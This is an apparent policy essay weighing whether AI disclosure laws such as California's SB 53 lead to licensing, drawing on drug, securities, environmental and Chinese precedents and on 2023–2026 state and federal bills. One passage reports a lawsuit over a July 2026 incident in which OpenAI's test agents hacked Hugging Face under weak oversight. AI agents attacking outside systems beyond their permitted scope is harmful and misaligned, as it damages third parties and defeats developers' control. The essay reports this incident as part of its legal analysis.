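Suppose, purely for illustration, that licensing has a 20 percent chance of arriving if a transparency law fails and a 25 percent chance if it passes. Let B be the law's own net benefit, leaving licensing aside, and let C be the net cost of licensing to society. The law adds 5 percentage points to the chance of licensing, so the slippery-slope objection succeeds only if

0.05 × C > B

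In other words, licensing has to be more than 20 times as harmful as the transparency law is beneficial. The answer would be the same if the law raised the chance of licensing from 70 to 75 percent instead of from 20 to 25 percent, so an objector has to show more than that licensing is likely. The table sets the law's own benefit at 3 units and varies the other figures.

| Chance of licensing with the law | Value of licensing | Effect through licensing | Law's own benefit | Total |
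|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 25% | Costs 100 | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Rises to 25% | Costs 40 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Falls to 15% | Costs 100 | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Rises to 25% | Benefits of 100 | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Falls to 15% | Benefits of 100 | −5 | +3 | −2 |

The objection succeeds only in the first row. In the third, the modest law satisfies public demand and prevents licensing, so people who fear licensing have the most reason to support the law. In the fourth, licensing would do good, so the chance that the law leads to it is a reason to pass the law. In the last, safety advocates have a slippery-slope objection to a weak law if licensing is needed and the law makes it less likely.

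Nobody can measure a change of 5 percentage points in the chance of a future law, so it is more practical to ask how large the change would have to be for the objection to succeed. The break-even point is B divided by C, the law's benefit divided by the harm of licensing. If licensing is 10 times as harmful as the law is good, the law must raise the chance of licensing by more than 10 percentage points. If licensing is 50 times as harmful, anything above 2 points is enough. Someone who thinks SB 53 could prevent a disaster should therefore tolerate a larger increase in the chance of licensing than someone who thinks it achieves almost nothing.

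The formula leaves out timing. A transparency law might bring licensing forward by three years without changing the chance that it eventually arrives. If licensing does 10 units of harm a year, the transparency law would then cause 30 units of harm through licensing.

It also assumes that the licensing system would be equally harmful with or without the transparency law. People who favor passing transparency laws first expect the reports to help lawmakers write better rules. Suppose they are right, and a licensing system designed after some years of reporting would do 70 units of harm rather than 100. Without the transparency law, the expected harm from licensing is 20 percent of 100, or 20 units. With it, the expected harm is 25 percent of 70, or 17.5 units, so an opponent of licensing is better off even though the law makes licensing more likely.

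## Whether disclosure laws in other fields turned into permits

Some disclosure laws in other fields are old enough that we can see what came after them. The table compares five of these laws. "Approval" here means that an official can stop a product or project from going ahead.

| First law | What it required | Did approval follow? | Trigger | Did the first law contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
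| US drug law, 1906 | Honest labels | Yes: a veto after 32 years, full approval after 56 | Mass poisoning in 1937, thalidomide in 1962 | Partly, through the agency that enforced it |
| China's algorithm filings, 2022 | A filing soon after launch | Yes, in practice, for public generative AI after 17 months | The arrival of ChatGPT | It supplied a procedure, but the state already had the power |
| Securities Act, 1933 | Disclosure before a public sale | No, though companies have always had to wait | None | Does not apply |
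| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Yearly reports on toxic releases | Not for the reports, but stricter air rules came in 1990 | A long campaign for cleaner air | Somewhat, by supplying figures |
| CEQA, 1970 | Environmental studies by public agencies | No new permit, but within two years existing permits depended on a study | A court ruling in 1972 | Yes, through its vague wording |

Two of the five led to approval requirements, but this doesn't show that 40 percent of disclosure laws do, because duller cases get forgotten. People remember drug law because of how it ended, and CEQA entered the AI debate because it went badly. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) mentions New York City's rule that chain restaurants must post calories on their menus. The city later tried to cap the size of sugary drinks, and the courts struck the cap down, but restaurants still don't need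 approval for a recipe. Adding enough examples like this would make escalation look rare.

To reliably measure how often disclosure laws turn into permits, a researcher would have to list every disclosure law that a group of legislatures passed in some period, regardless of what followed, and then track each one for decades. The researcher would also need to compare the fields those laws covered with fields that had no disclosure law, because some of those end up with permits anyway.

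### Drug labels and drug approval

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels and made manufacturers name certain ingredients, such as alcohol, opium and cocaine, but it did not make them test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent. By the FDA's count it killed 107 people, many of them children. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", which was reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

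Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The FDA calls this "pre-market approval", but an application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency objected or extended the period. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the agency to approve a drug and to provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. Pharmaceutical Executive dates the modern approval process to that year.

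A disaster triggered each change, but the 1906 law also helped bring about the first. It gave enforcement work to the agency that became the FDA, and in 1933 the agency asked Congress to replace the law. Senators had been fighting over a bill for four years when the elixir went on sale. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the slippery slope that opponents of SB 53 fear, because the agency enforcing the original law sought more power and a disaster led Congress to grant it.

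The agency also had a good reason to want more power, because honest labels had not made drugs safe. FDA's *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?* attributes the political will for reform to public outrage over legal products that poisoned, maimed and killed people. The elixir deaths support this account, though an agency would prefer it to one about its own ambitions.

The 1938 law contributed more directly to the 1962 law. By 1962 the FDA had received 13,000 applications from drug companies, so Congress only had to change the default in a working system. The hearings that led to the new law began in 1959 and were partly about high prices. Then thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused thousands of birth defects in Europe. The FDA had refused to approve it, which made the agency more credible, and Congress passed the law unanimously.

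Two other facts count against the idea that licensing grows out of disclosure. First, the chronology *History of Federal Regulation* begins with the Biologics Act of 1902, which required licences for makers of products such as vaccines. Congress adopted licensing in this neighbouring field four years before it passed the labelling law. Second, the duty that most resembles SB 53's incident reports arrived together with full approval, in the 1962 amendments. According to the FDA, these required companies to send it reports of adverse reactions.

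The 32-year wait for a veto in drug law depended on when the poisoning happened, so there is no reason to expect AI law to take as long. The same wait after a law passed in 2025 would end in 2057.

### Filings in China

China followed a disclosure rule for algorithms with a security assessment for generative AI 17 months later. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion had to file information about them with the Cyberspace Administration of China. They had ten working days after the service started to do so, so the filing could not delay a launch. ChatGPT appeared that November, and Chinese companies hurried to build rivals. In August 2023, new rules required generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment as well as file their algorithms.

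China's 2023 rules still use the term "filing", but in practice companies wait for the regulator's clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. Baidu released its Ernie Bot widely at the end of August 2023, after it had clearance. The system began as notification and has become de facto licensing.

The filing system made the change easier because officials already had a procedure and a definition of the services that mattered to them. But the definition predated the filings. It came from a 2018 rule that required security assessments for internet services that could sway public opinion. Commercial websites had needed licences since 2000. With those powers, the government probably didn't need an algorithm register to start approving chatbots.

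The Chinese case still shows how a regulator can turn a filing into a permit, without renaming it, just by delaying acceptance. This can't happen under SB 53, since no release depends on an official accepting a filing. It is slightly more realistic in New York, where an official could try to hold up a release by finding fault with a developer's disclosure statement, although the developer could ask a court to intervene.

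### Two laws that kept to disclosure

In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress deliberately chose disclosure over approval. Kansas had passed a law in 1911 that let an official refuse a share offering he considered unfair, and many states copied it. Congress instead required companies to file a statement about their business, finances and risks before selling securities to the public. Ninety-three years later, federal officials still do not decide whether an investment is a good one, and a company breaks the law if it tells buyers that those officials have approved it. In 1996 Congress also stopped the states from judging the merits of nationally listed securities.

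Under the Securities Act, companies can't complete a sale of securities until their registration statement takes effect, which happens after 20 days unless regulators find it incomplete or misleading. In practice, most companies going public give up the automatic date and answer questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff until the staff are satisfied. This can take months, but the commission can't reject an offering for being a bad investment.

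If California required SB 53's transparency report 30 days before a release and let the Attorney General block the release if the report was misleading, the law would work much more like the Securities Act. Companies would face some of the delay they fear from licensing, even though no official would judge whether a model was safe. Whether SB 53 becomes a permit could therefore depend on when the report is due as well as which topics it must cover.

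In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compare disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI, and conclude that these categories are malleable. The waiting period in securities law and the sixty-day rule in the 1938 drug law are good examples. The securities law is a disclosure law and the FDA describes the drug law as approval, yet both let a company go ahead if the regulator does nothing.

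Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India. Factories must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and anyone can look up the figures. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains that such laws are supposed to work through public pressure while leaving companies free to choose how they cut pollution. SB 53 relies on much the same idea.

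Reported releases fell after the inventory began, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall it caused. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* linked petroleum refineries' reports to census data on the same plants. It concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effectiveness and underestimated the benefits of ordinary pollution limits. If reporting did make refineries cleaner, it was most probably because state and local governments used the data. If AI reports work in the same way, their value will depend on whether officials read them and can act on what they find.

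Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states passed the data on to the public, the total weight of chemicals released fell, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. This can happen when a factory releases much less of a fairly mild chemical but keeps releasing a small amount of a very dangerous one. AI developers could similarly reduce the number of incidents they have to report without making a catastrophe less likely.

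Evidence from other environmental disclosure rules is more encouraging. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that power plants covered by a federal greenhouse gas reporting program cut their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7 percent. Part of that cut was not a real reduction, because companies that also owned uncovered plants shifted emissions to them. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that toxic emissions fell when states enacted or strengthened freedom of information laws. The public cannot use such laws to obtain the confidential reports that AI developers send to California.

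The inventory has never turned into a permit requirement, but it may have helped stricter laws pass. In 1990 Congress ordered new emission standards for 189 toxic air pollutants and required large sources of pollution to hold operating permits. Supporters could cite the inventory's first national figures, which showed industry releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Campaigners had wanted tougher rules long before the inventory existed, so the figures probably strengthened a campaign that would have gone ahead without them.

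In the same year, the Pollution Prevention Act added to what factories had to report and encouraged them to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that the Act had a significant effect on toxic releases. Some of the effect credited to the original inventory may therefore be due to this later law, which extended disclosure without requiring factories to get approval.

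### CEQA and the meaning of "project"

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) started as a duty on government. Before certain activities, the 1970 act required state and local agencies to write an environmental impact report describing the likely damage, ways to reduce it and possible alternatives. A local agency had to do this for any significant "project they intend to carry out", but the act did not define "project".

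In April 1971 a company applied to Mono County for a permit to build 184 apartments, a restaurant and shops near the ski resort of Mammoth. The planning commission approved the permit 16 days later. Opponents sued because the county had not written an impact report. The county and the company answered that the act requiring such reports covered only public works, and that the county was not going to "carry out" a private development.

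The opponents won in the California Supreme Court's *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972). The judges held that, for the law to apply, the government needed only "some minimal link" with an activity, and that granting a permit was enough. The law's main author swore that he had meant to include private projects, but another member of the Assembly swore the opposite. The court halted construction while it considered the case and ruled 17 months after the company applied.

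Four months before the Supreme Court's ruling, a California Superior Court had stopped another large development in *Concerned Citizens of Palm Desert v. Board of Supervisors* (1972). The same lawyer represented the opponents in both cases. The Supreme Court's ruling still surprised many agencies, and some local attorneys advised them to halt construction on buildings that already had permits.

The legislature wrote the court's reading into law instead of reversing it, with only a four-month exemption to ease the transition, Rossmann (1997) recalls in *The 25-Year Legacy of Friends of Mammoth*. Rossmann, who had worked on the case as a judge's clerk, adds that the court went beyond disclosure when it wrote in a footnote that an agency should not approve a harmful project if it could reduce the harm or choose a feasible alternative. Legislators accepted this too in 1976, but let agencies decide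 what was feasible and whether other benefits outweighed the damage.

CEQA grew from a modest law into a demanding one within two years, and a court's Mammoth ruling extended it to private building before legislators voted on the change. This supports OpenAI's complaint that lawmakers had not understood CEQA's broader impacts. The Mammoth ruling rested on a preference for broad interpretation, and the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) similarly requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

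But the court in 1972 did not invent a permit. Mono County could already refuse the apartments, and the ruling only told it what to study before deciding. The delays that made CEQA notorious depend on that existing power:

1. A builder needs a permit from a public body.
2. The public body has to study the environmental effects before it grants the permit.
3. Opponents sue, claiming that the study is missing or inadequate.
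4. A court cancels or suspends the permit, and the builder has to stop.

SB 53 isn't tied to any permit, so the sequence can't begin. If a court found a safety framework inadequate, it would have no permit to cancel. Judges can stretch an undefined word like "project", but reading an approval system into the law would go much further. SB 53 also defines the terms its duties depend on, including "deploy" and "frontier model".

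CEQA does not apply to every permit. The California Natural Resources Agency's *Guidelines for Implementation of the California Environmental Quality Act* limit it to discretionary projects, in which an official has a real choice, and exclude ministerial ones, in which an official only checks an application against fixed requirements. The California Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Protecting Our Water and Environmental Resources v. County of Stanislaus*, stating that discretionary projects need some level of environmental review unless they are exempt.

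California has used this distinction to undo some of CEQA's effects. The National Law Review's *2022 CEQA Legislative Recap* describes a law that gives certain housing projects a ministerial review, which exempts them from CEQA. When officials have no discretion, there is no environmental review to sue over. New York's disclosure statement for AI developers looks ministerial at most. Under SB 53, officials don't make even a ministerial decision. The law requires a developer to explain how it reviews risks "as part of the decision to deploy", but the developer conducts the review and makes the decision itself, with no equivalent of a planning commission.

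The comparison with CEQA would be much closer if California later created a licence for AI models and made it depend on the SB 53 reports. If members of the public could also sue over an inadequate report, an already slow licensing system could become far slower. This is a reason to worry about combining disclosure with licensing and private lawsuits, but it doesn't show that disclosure leads to the other two.

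CEQA's history also shows how long a dispute over a report can last. Inyo County sued Los Angeles in November 1972 over its pumping of groundwater from the Owens Valley, and the case ended in May 1997, after the courts had twice rejected the city's impact reports. Rossmann, who represented the county for 21 years, considers the result a triumph because Los Angeles agreed to restore water to a river it had diverted in 1913. A developer waiting to build would see a 25-year dispute differently. The pumping was a public project, so CEQA applied to it even on the narrow reading that the court rejected in the Mammoth case.

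### Whether lawsuits could still cause delay

SB 53 gives outsiders little to sue over. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It could have faced millions of dollars in penalties for the alleged violation, but only the Attorney General could seek them, and the model was already out. Under CEQA, a group with a similar complaint about a building could have asked a judge to halt the work.

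Employees have more power in court. Whistleblowers can sue on their own behalf, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A judge with reasonable cause to believe that a company has retaliated can grant a temporary order, which stays in force during an appeal. Such an order might give a dismissed engineer her job back, but it would be an odd basis for stopping a model release.

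A lawsuit to block a model's release is more plausible under other laws. SB 53's duties add to those under existing law and do not limit existing remedies. California's unfair competition law allows courts to stop unlawful or deceptive business practices, and plaintiffs can sometimes use it to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue. A plaintiff could argue that releasing a model in breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice and ask a court to stop it. But private plaintiffs would have to show that they had lost money or property, which would rule out most campaigners. A court might also decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. Such a suit could therefore delay a release, but it would be much harder to bring than a CEQA suit against a building.

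Companies can also sue to delay the laws. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block a different California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. According to IAPP, a judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.

The most serious test so far began on November 16, 2026, when California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and alleges that it had assured the public such tests were strictly controlled. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices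 and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

Such an order could slow a developer considerably. The agents ran on experimental models, so a judge might restrict training and testing as well as release. But the complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both decades older than SB 53, so California could have brought such a case even if it had never passed a transparency law.

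SB 53 could still make later cases of this kind easier to bring, because a prosecutor can compare the promises in a published safety framework with what the company did. The comparison with CEQA holds only in that required documents can become evidence in expensive lawsuits that legislators did not plan for.

Such a lawsuit is harder to win than one about an impact report, though. An opponent of a building can win by showing that the report left out something important, even if the building would do no harm. Bonta has to persuade a judge that OpenAI endangered or misled the public. The company can keep releasing models while the case goes on unless the judge orders it to stop.

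## What followed the first AI reporting rules, 2023 to 2026

Drug law took 32 years to go from requiring honest labels to letting the government veto drugs. American reporting rules for frontier AI are only three years old, so their history can't yet show where they will lead. But governments have already passed, weakened, copied and revoked enough of them to test one part of the slippery-slope objection, the claim that each step tends to be stricter than the last.

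### The first reporting duty and the first licence

President Biden created the first American reporting duty for frontier AI in an executive order of October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

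In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Because the reporting duty depended on that order, reporting became voluntary again after less than fifteen months.

A week before the revocation, however, the Commerce Department had used the same threshold in a licensing rule. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mainly restricted exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted many transfers by American and allied companies, and it did not apply to weights already published. A company could still release a closed model to customers from its own American servers without a licence. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration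 announced that it would rescind the rule.

Officials took a definition from the reporting rule, but they already had the power to refuse approval, as in China. The government had been licensing exports of sensitive technology for decades, and it wanted to keep the weights away from rival states rather than decide which models were safe to sell. Someone who fears a slippery slope could still fairly cite this case, since a number written for a reporting duty was reused in a licensing rule in under fifteen months.

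### California and New York settle for disclosure

The first state bill to pass a legislature was much stricter than the laws that followed it. California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have banned unreasonable risks, required audits, and required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

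A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold. His objection to regulating models by size therefore can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The bills differed far more in the duties they placed on developers.

Legislators in other states drew a similar lesson from the veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills then pending in California, New York and Michigan and found that legislators had shifted toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Some sponsors may have made this shift for tactical reasons while still wanting the stricter law, as an opponent of licensing could argue. If so, they wanted strict rules before any state had a transparency law.

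New York's RAISE Act became weaker after the legislature passed it. Under an unusual state procedure, described in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the changes as a separate bill. Governor Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), and legislators introduced the changes on January 6.

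| | As the legislature passed it in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Number of deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Test for the companies with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
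| Highest penalty for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement and a new state office | No | Yes |

The amended act is stricter in some ways, since it counts smaller disasters and has an office that can add reporting duties. But removing the ban reduced New York's law from a substantive safety standard to mandatory disclosure.

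SB 53 probably contributed to New York dropping the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes worries that national developers would face a patchwork of rules, and says the governor's amendments brought New York's act closer to California's. Without SB 53, there would have been no existing law to match. Hochul might still have vetoed the ban or asked for other changes, so New York might have dropped it anyway. Even so, this is the clearest case of a transparency law influencing a second state's law, and it moved that law toward disclosure.

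### Illinois adds audits

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* rates the bill as having broad support from sponsors in both parties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The act goes further than those laws by requiring annual independent audits from January 1, 2028.

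Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which companies must show that their safety processes work as intended instead of only describing them. The objectors predicted this kind of progression. But Cooley also compares the audits to those in the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on designing online services for children. Illinois legislators could have found the idea in either place, or in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that predated SB 53 and would also have required audits.

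The audits also do not change the state's role. Akerman likens SB 315 to securities law because it does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

Dunne (2026) suspects that California's disclosure rules, New York's oversight office and Illinois's audits were intentionally coordinated. If he is right, states could move toward licensing together, with each one adding a layer that none would have passed alone. His evidence is that the laws share their scope, definitions and main duties, but legislators who copied another state's bill would have produced the same similarities.

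Some of the pressure for similar laws came from industry. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three-state framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". A developer that has to comply in every state benefits when the laws are identical, even if each new one adds a little work. Industry support for matching laws makes it easier for another state to copy SB 53 and harder for it to pass something very different.

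The laws will also cover more models without new legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. The heaviest duties will spread more slowly because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

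California lawmakers carried over two bills from 2025 into 2026 that concern those who check AI models. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Under either design, developers could still release uncertified models. Licensing or listing the checkers would make audits easier to require later but leave developers' own duties unchanged.

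The table puts the completed steps in order.

| Date | Step | Resulting degree of regulation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report to the government | Mandatory reporting | Stricter |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No state duty | Unchanged |
| January 2025 | Commerce issues its export rule | Prior approval, but only for sending weights abroad | Stricter, until the administration abandoned it in May |
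| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Voluntary publication | Looser |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Mandatory disclosure | Stricter than no law, looser than SB 1047 |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Hochul signs and amends the RAISE Act | Mandatory disclosure | Stricter than no law, looser than the bill the legislature passed |
| July 2026 | Governor Pritzker signs SB 315 | Independent audit | Stricter |

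Taken alone, the state laws do become stricter, but there are only three, and Newsom signed the first less than ten months before Pritzker signed the last. Counting laws also leaves out the states that passed none. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

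### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered much stronger powers than any state has adopted. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to licensing. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that did not take part, or refused to hand over information such as code or weights, could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet in the tests, but the department would control when they took place, so a slow programme could delay a release much as a licensing agency would. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

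The most developed proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on June 4, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months by licensed auditors, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and $300 million over three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, a sunset provision that few frontier AI proposals include.

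The sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

1. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
2. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an annual audit.
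3. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would fall in the top tier. It also credits the bill with closing a gap in the June draft, which would have let a company with plenty of investors but no revenue train frontier models without any obligations under it. The lowest tier has no revenue test, so such a company would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

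The bill goes beyond the Illinois audits in its top tier, where the verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is substantive but vague. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug research with a small chance of a pandemic. Trahan's summary mentions no duty to wait for a favourable assessment before releasing a model, so the verifier's opinion would not be a licence.

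If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

- A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days.
- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, unless the secretary renewed it on a fresh finding.
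- The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court.
- Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

This falls short of licensing, because the government would have to act first and carry the burden of proof. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Its other safeguards against drift toward licensing are less consistent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the coverage thresholds by rule but not lower them, so they could exempt companies but not add any. But they could keep tightening the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which they would have to review every year.

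Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

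The bills from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) go furthest. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they would ban superintelligence and pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

| Bill | Strongest power | Must a developer wait for the government? | Status |
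|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bars deployment by developers outside the testing programme | Yes for testing, though the bill sets no pass mark | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce can suspend a model for 90 days at a time | No | Sent to two House committees in July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | No | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
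| Sanders and Casar bills | Pause, then federal review | Yes | In committee |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. OpenAI's call that month for mandatory national rules makes federal legislation somewhat more likely, but it came after all the House bills on suspending or shutting down models had been introduced.

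### The attempts to override state law

Supporters of looser rules have mainly sought federal preemption of state laws, with less success in Congress than supporters of stricter rules have had in the states. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed, and PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports a plan for a third, as part of a package on children's online safety.

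President Trump meanwhile tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that his order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

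This pressure has not removed a duty from any of the three frontier laws, but it may have influenced Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued over that law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based on giving notice. The change moved Colorado down the scale toward disclosure, as New York had moved earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC as saying that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

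Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws have also come to include safety rules. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The June 2026 draft combined a three-year freeze with audits, and 203 state legislators from 42 states still signed a letter against the freeze. The FRONTIER Act added emergency orders and narrowed the preemption to new duties on transparency, auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the act is aimed at.

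That clause might not block state licensing. A state that required its own approval before a release could argue that a licence is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report, and that Congress had left it free to act. A court might disagree, since a licensing scheme would almost certainly require reports and tests. But anyone who accepts federal reporting duties in return for protection against state licensing should ask for a clause that mentions licensing.

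### After the November elections

The elections of November 2026 made stricter federal rules more likely and broad preemption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto.

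On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before then. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

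A floor would be worse than the July version for people who fear licensing, because it would add federal duties and still let all fifty states pass stricter rules. It would also remove the main thing industry was getting in exchange, which may be why the bill's Republican sponsor hasn't signed on.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release. Whether that would amount to licensing depends on what happens if a model fails its audit or the audit is late. Democrats are divided over licensing, and one proposal would give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's. Because a charter is permission to operate, it would license the developer, and other rules would cover each model.

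### What caused the stricter proposals

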